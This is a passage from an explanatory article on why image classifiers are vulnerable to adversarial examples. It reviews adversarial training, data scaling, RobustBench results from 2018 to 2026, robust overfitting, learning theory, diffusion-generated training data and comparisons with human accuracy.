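Implicit bias supplies the step that was missing from the explanation, which is why training would select a fragile classifier. Claim (b), that an average loss puts no effective constraint on improbable inputs, implies only that such classifiers are possible. In the example with 100 clusters, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the averaging boundary lies 5.5 standard deviations from each centre. Natural inputs cross it about once in 70 million, so the weakness barely affects the loss. According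 to claim (c), an attacker supplies exactly the inputs that the noise would almost never produce. Claim (a) adds nothing to this explanation, because a larger sample only gives the network a better estimate of the same average.

With the same data and objective, a different activation function can lead to a robust network, so minimising empirical risk is not sufficient to cause adversarial examples, even where the loss gives little or no weight to improbable inputs. They arise when the objective allows both robust and fragile classifiers, and the algorithm and network design lead training to a fragile one.

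That reasoning applies only where a robust classifier fits the data as well as a fragile one. If a network has to fit wrong labels in the training set, or if faint patterns improve accuracy, the objective itself can favour the fragile classifier. Changing the optimiser or the activation function would then not be enough, because a robust classifier would have a higher empirical risk.

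## What changing the training objective and adding data have achieved, 2018 to 2026

Defences against adversarial examples also test explanations of them. If networks are fragile because ERM minimises the wrong risk, minimising adversarial risk on the same photographs should make them more robust. Adding photographs without changing the objective should help if the problem is a small sample. Researchers have tried each change alone and both together.

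### Changing only the objective

Adversarial training replaces the empirical risk with its adversarial counterpart. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, it looks for the parameters θ of a network f_θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i)$$

The attacker solves the inner problem and the learner the outer one. A training step on a batch B of CIFAR-10 images starts with a random change δᵢ to each image, within the budget. The attack then repeats the following update seven times, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255:

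$$\delta_i \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_i+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)\big)$$

The clip function cuts every value back to the range from −ε to ε. The learner then takes an ordinary gradient step with learning rate η, using the attacked images instead of the originals:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)$$

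This last update treats the changes δᵢ as fixed, although they depend on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network and a seven-step attack. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around the same image, the final losses were all very similar, so the attack probably gets close to the maximum that gradient methods can find. The adversarial loss also fell steadily during training.

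A single step of adversarial training on the fragile classifier f₂ = sign(x₁ + 100x₂) lowers the weight on x₂, which ERM never changes. With a budget of 0.01, the attack moves the positive input (1, 0) to (0.99, −0.01). If the loss is the logistic loss ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score in favour of the correct class, and the learning rate is 1, the step raises the weight on x₁ by about 0.5 and lowers the weight on x₂ by 0.005.

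On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. RobustBench lists their method at 44.0% under AutoAttack, and an ordinarily trained network at 0.0%. Both networks learned from the same 50,000 photographs, so the improvement can't come from a larger sample. This is strong evidence for claim (b), that an average loss does not constrain the network on improbable inputs. Mixup also replaces ERM, but it trains the network on blends of training images rather than on adversarial examples, and it did not help against multi-step attacks.

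Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large network. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on one-step FGSM examples overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Part of the remaining adversarial risk was therefore approximation error, because a robust boundary is more complicated than one that only has to separate the natural images.

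### Adding only data

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks included geometric masks, noise, corruptions and changes of artistic style, with no limit on the size of the change. On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of training images. At that rate, it would fall by about 13 points between the smallest data set and the largest.

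Even this small benefit may not come from the data alone. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a reduction of 13.4 points. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection, and models trained on about 155 times as much data did no better. The study tested visible changes rather than adversarial examples in the narrow sense, so it is only indirect evidence about small perturbations. But it agrees with Kindermans and Staats's squiggle experiment, in which a network trained on 66 million images was still fragile. Adding more natural images does little by itself, which counts against claim (a), that adversarial examples come from leftover sampling errors.

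### Robust accuracy from 2018 to 2026

Combining the two changes has worked better. These RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show what extra images add to adversarial training:

| Year and training | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2018, adversarial | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2020, adversarial | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
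| 2020, adversarial | Real images from elsewhere | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021, adversarial | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023, adversarial | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024, adversarial | None | 86.1% | 58.1% |
| 2024, adversarial | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The two results for 2020 give the cleanest comparison of training with and without extra real images, because they come from the same paper and use the same network design. The extra images raised robust accuracy by nearly nine percentage points and clean accuracy by nearly six. Without extra images, better methods raised robust accuracy from 44.0% to 58.1% over six years, and 58.1% is the leaderboard's best result without them. Extra images account for most of the remaining improvement.

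The 73.7% result still leads the benchmark. A modified version of the same network scores 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack tailored to the modification lowers its score to 73.1%. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the benchmark's newest model dated from 2024.

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack in Bunzel's survey is 62.1%. That model uses the same modification, so a tailored attack might lower its accuracy too. Outside the leaderboard, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a max-norm robust accuracy of 71.0% for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

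Bunzel also compared the clean accuracy of each robust model with that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts such a loss, but much of the loss on CIFAR-10 seems to come from a shortage of data. In the table, networks adversarially trained with hundreds of millions of generated images come within about a point of the ordinary network. This comparison somewhat understates the loss, because the ordinary network was not trained on generated images.

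### Overfitting to the attacked images

In 2020 Rice and colleagues found that the gap in robustness between training and test images, which Schmidt and colleagues had observed, grows during adversarial training. Shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, robust accuracy starts to fall on test images but keeps rising on training images, a pattern called robust overfitting. Clean accuracy stays stable, so monitoring it alone would not reveal the problem. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as regularisation and training on altered copies of the images, worked no better than stopping training early.

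Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, attribute robust overfitting to the difference between the training sample and the true distribution. Adversarial training protects against small changes to the images in the sample, but not against the sample containing too few images of some kind. Their method therefore lets the attacker first change the images, within an average budget ε, and then change how often each kind of image appears, within a budget γ. They report that training against both changes significantly reduces robust overfitting, which supports their explanation.

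They also prove that with enough data, the training loss under a slightly enlarged budget is very likely to be an upper limit on the adversarial risk. For n training images, the probability that this fails is at most

$$e^{-\gamma n}\left(\frac4\delta\right)^{m}$$

where m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible inputs, and δ depends on how much the budget grows. Liu and colleagues argue that m is manageable because CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 dimensions. But covering a 26-dimensional cube with balls whose radius is a tenth of its side takes more than 10²⁹ of them. With 50,000 images, the bound is then useless for any reasonable γ. The experiments are better support for the method than the theorem.

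### Blind spots between the training images

If adversarial training protects only images near the training images, test images far from all of them should be easier to attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested this on networks trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. They represented images by a network's internal activations and measured each test image's average distance to the five nearest training images. Attacks on correctly classified test images succeeded more often as this distance grew. The pattern held for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, whether the activations came from an ordinary or an adversarially trained network.

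Accuracy was a poor guide to robustness across the three data sets. Attacks fooled the Fashion-MNIST network on 6.4% of correctly classified images and the CIFAR-10 network on 37.9%, though both had a clean accuracy of about 86% to 87%. The Fashion-MNIST test images were also much closer in distribution to their training images than the CIFAR-10 test images were to theirs. However, the perturbation limits differed (0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10), so this comparison is weaker than the one within each data set. Even within a data set, distance may not be the cause, because unusual images may lie closer to a decision boundary.

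In a more direct experiment, Zhang and colleagues lowered the contrast of MNIST test digits by rescaling the pixel values, which turned the black background grey (0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1) and left the strokes white. The network still classified 98.1% of the digits correctly. But attacks with a budget of 0.21 succeeded on 99.95% of them, compared with 9.7% of the original digits at the larger budget of 0.3.

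These digits may be close to the training images by the study's measure, since the distances hardly changed in a similar test without the grey background. A simpler explanation for the lost robustness is that the training attacks could raise a black background to 0.3 at most. An attack on the grey digits can raise the background to 0.51, a level that adversarial training never covered. Robustness therefore did not carry over to mildly shifted data, although ordinary accuracy did. This supports claim (c), that attackers exploit inputs from a different distribution. It also extends claim (b), because minimising adversarial risk does not constrain the network beyond the images and attack budget it covers.

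Later results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show that Zhang and colleagues were too pessimistic about adversarial training, though more than a quarter of images remain vulnerable on both. They had concluded that it could not scale to data as varied as photographs, because no practical training set would cover all the blind spots.

### When the best robust fit to the sample is the wrong choice

A classifier that exactly minimises the empirical adversarial risk can still perform poorly under attack. Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved this in *VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019). The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. If it is finite, ERM is guaranteed to learn accurately from enough examples. They describe a family with a VC dimension of at most 1 for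 which this guarantee does not hold under attack. For any sample size and any rule that picks a classifier from the family, including minimising the empirical adversarial risk, there is a distribution on which the rule fails even though some classifier in the family has zero adversarial risk.

A small example with 300 images of the same class shows the idea behind the proof. Every classifier in the family labels all 300 correctly, but exactly 100 have a weak spot next to them, which is an input within the budget that the classifier mislabels. The family contains one classifier for each choice of 100 images, and no two classifiers share a weak spot. Only 200 of the 300 images occur in nature, all equally often, so one classifier has all its weak spots next to the 100 images that never occur.

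Suppose the learner has seen 100 of the 200 natural images. Every classifier with no adversarial errors on this sample has its 100 weak spots among the 200 images the learner has not seen, half of which are natural. The sample doesn't distinguish between these classifiers, so the learner will typically choose one with about 50 weak spots next to natural images, for an adversarial risk of 25%. Seeing all 200 natural images would solve the problem here, but the theorem combines ever larger versions of the example so that no sample size is always enough.

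A majority vote over the whole family has no weak spots, because only one classifier is wrong at each classifier's weak spots. The vote is a classifier outside the family. Montasser and colleagues prove that every family with a finite VC dimension has a learner that succeeds by going outside the family in a similar way, although the number of examples in their guarantee can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

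The theorem strengthens the case for a refined version of claim (a), that finite-sample error is large for adversarial risk and negligible for expected risk. Nobody has shown that this obstacle affects image networks in practice. Large networks can represent many combinations of simpler classifiers, so going outside the family matters less for them.

### The optimiser matters more under attack

Adversarial training has an implicit bias too. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, analyse this for linear classifiers under max-norm attacks. They assume that some weight vector w\* classifies every input correctly, even under attack. Apart from a term that is the same for both, their upper bounds on the adversarial risk are

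$$\text{gradient descent:}\quad\frac{\|w^*\|_2\,\big(\max_i\|x_i\|_2+\varepsilon\sqrt d\big)}{2\sqrt n}$$

$$\text{coordinate descent:}\quad\frac{\|w^*\|_1\,\big(\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}+\varepsilon\big)}{2\sqrt n}$$

Gradient descent favours weights with a small Euclidean length, and coordinate descent favours weights with a small sum of absolute values. This difference matters because a max-norm attacker can change all d coordinates at once.

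If there are 3,072 coordinates, and w\* and every input have ten entries of size 1 and zeros elsewhere, the numerators are about 10 + 175ε for gradient descent and 42 + 10ε for coordinate descent. Gradient descent has the better guarantee without an attack, but with an attack budget of ε = 0.5 it needs about four times as many examples as coordinate descent for the same guarantee. If w\* instead depends on all the coordinates and the inputs are still mostly zeros, gradient descent has the better guarantee even under attack.

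In simulations with Gaussian data, the optimisers performed about equally well on new inputs after ordinary training, but after adversarial training gradient descent had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than coordinate descent. Writing each weight as a difference of two squares let gradient descent do much better without changing the set of possible classifiers. Tsilivis and colleagues also found evidence in deep networks that the choice of algorithm affects robustness more as the perturbations grow.

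These results suggest that implicit bias is part of the explanation. Changing the objective rules out classifiers that are fragile on the training images, but the training procedure still affects which of the remaining classifiers is learned. Some of the gap that looks like a shortage of data may come from this effect.

### Generated images

Extra photographs are hard to find for a fixed set of classes, so researchers turned to image generators. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare results for different numbers of generated images on CIFAR-10. All the networks are WideResNets, and the names give their depth and width:

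| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Longer training explains some of these gains, but probably not most. With a million generated images, doubling the length of training raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. On ImageNet, adding four million generated images also raised the robust accuracy of a ConvNeXt network from 49.4% to 54.3%.

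The CIFAR-10 generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, so its images contain no new observations of the world. The improvement from adding its images therefore does not by itself confirm Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robustness needs a larger sample. The photographs must already have held enough information for a robust accuracy of about 70%, but adversarial training alone did not extract it, so the limit was partly in the learning method. The generator has its own way of filling in what lies between training images, which seems to suit photographs better than the classifier's.

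Huang and colleagues tested this idea by using the diffusion model as a teacher. During adversarial training, they pushed the classifier's activations on each attacked image towards the diffusion model's activations on a lightly noised version of the original. Without generated images, this raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% and clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. With 20 million generated images, it added only about half a point of robust accuracy. Using a classifier trained on noisy images as the teacher gave slightly lower robust accuracy than using no teacher. The diffusion model's benefit as a teacher therefore came from learning to generate images, not just from training on noisy ones. Their best CIFAR-10 network, a vision transformer trained with 50 million generated images, reached 72.0% robust accuracy.

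### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far larger networks and more generated images could go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. For a network with N parameters and D training images, they fitted the test loss with

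$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images. The term with N shrinks as the network grows, so it resembles approximation error. The term with D resembles estimation error, and E is the loss that remains when N and D are both unlimited. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match.

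According to this law, the best way to use a hundred times as much computing power is to train a network about 9 times as large on about 11 times as many images. Earlier work had used networks that were too large for their training sets. With the same amount of computing power, a network less than a third the size of the previous record-setting one had a robust accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. A larger run gave the current record of 73.7%.

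Even with unlimited perfect images, the law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The exact ceiling is uncertain because the prediction extrapolates to several hundred million times the computation used in the record run and assumes the same training method. It is clearer that extra data and larger networks both help, but with strongly diminishing returns. If sampling error partly explains adversarial risk, removing it just by adding data and enlarging networks is impractical.

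As language models get larger, the computing power needed to make them robust may grow more slowly than the computing power needed to train them. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) used adversarial training on spam classifiers of different sizes until an attack that uses gradients to choose pieces of text succeeded less than 10% of the time. The computing power this took grew roughly as model size to the power 0.6, while that used for the original training grew in direct proportion to model size. At that rate, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much computing power for its defence. When a weaker attack supplied the training examples, no model reached the target, much as FGSM training had failed on images.

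### Comparison with people

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of the remaining error came from attacked images that people would also misclassify. They took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack and asked three members of their own team to classify the original and attacked versions. On average, the three classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25 points lower than for the originals. Assuming they would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

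Some of the attacked images no longer showed their original class. After one attack, for example, people disagreed with the label "horse" for a picture of a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, using the answers of the three people and GPT-4. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. These are not true adversarial examples, although they count as errors in the usual adversarial risk. A budget of 8/255 can therefore change what people see in some small photographs, at least when the attacker uses a robust network to compute the change.

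A theory of why networks are fragile doesn't need to explain errors on these images. On the remaining 9,273, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people. The human estimate comes from only three people, who saw images made to fool the network rather than them. Even so, invalid images account for well under half of the network's errors under attack.
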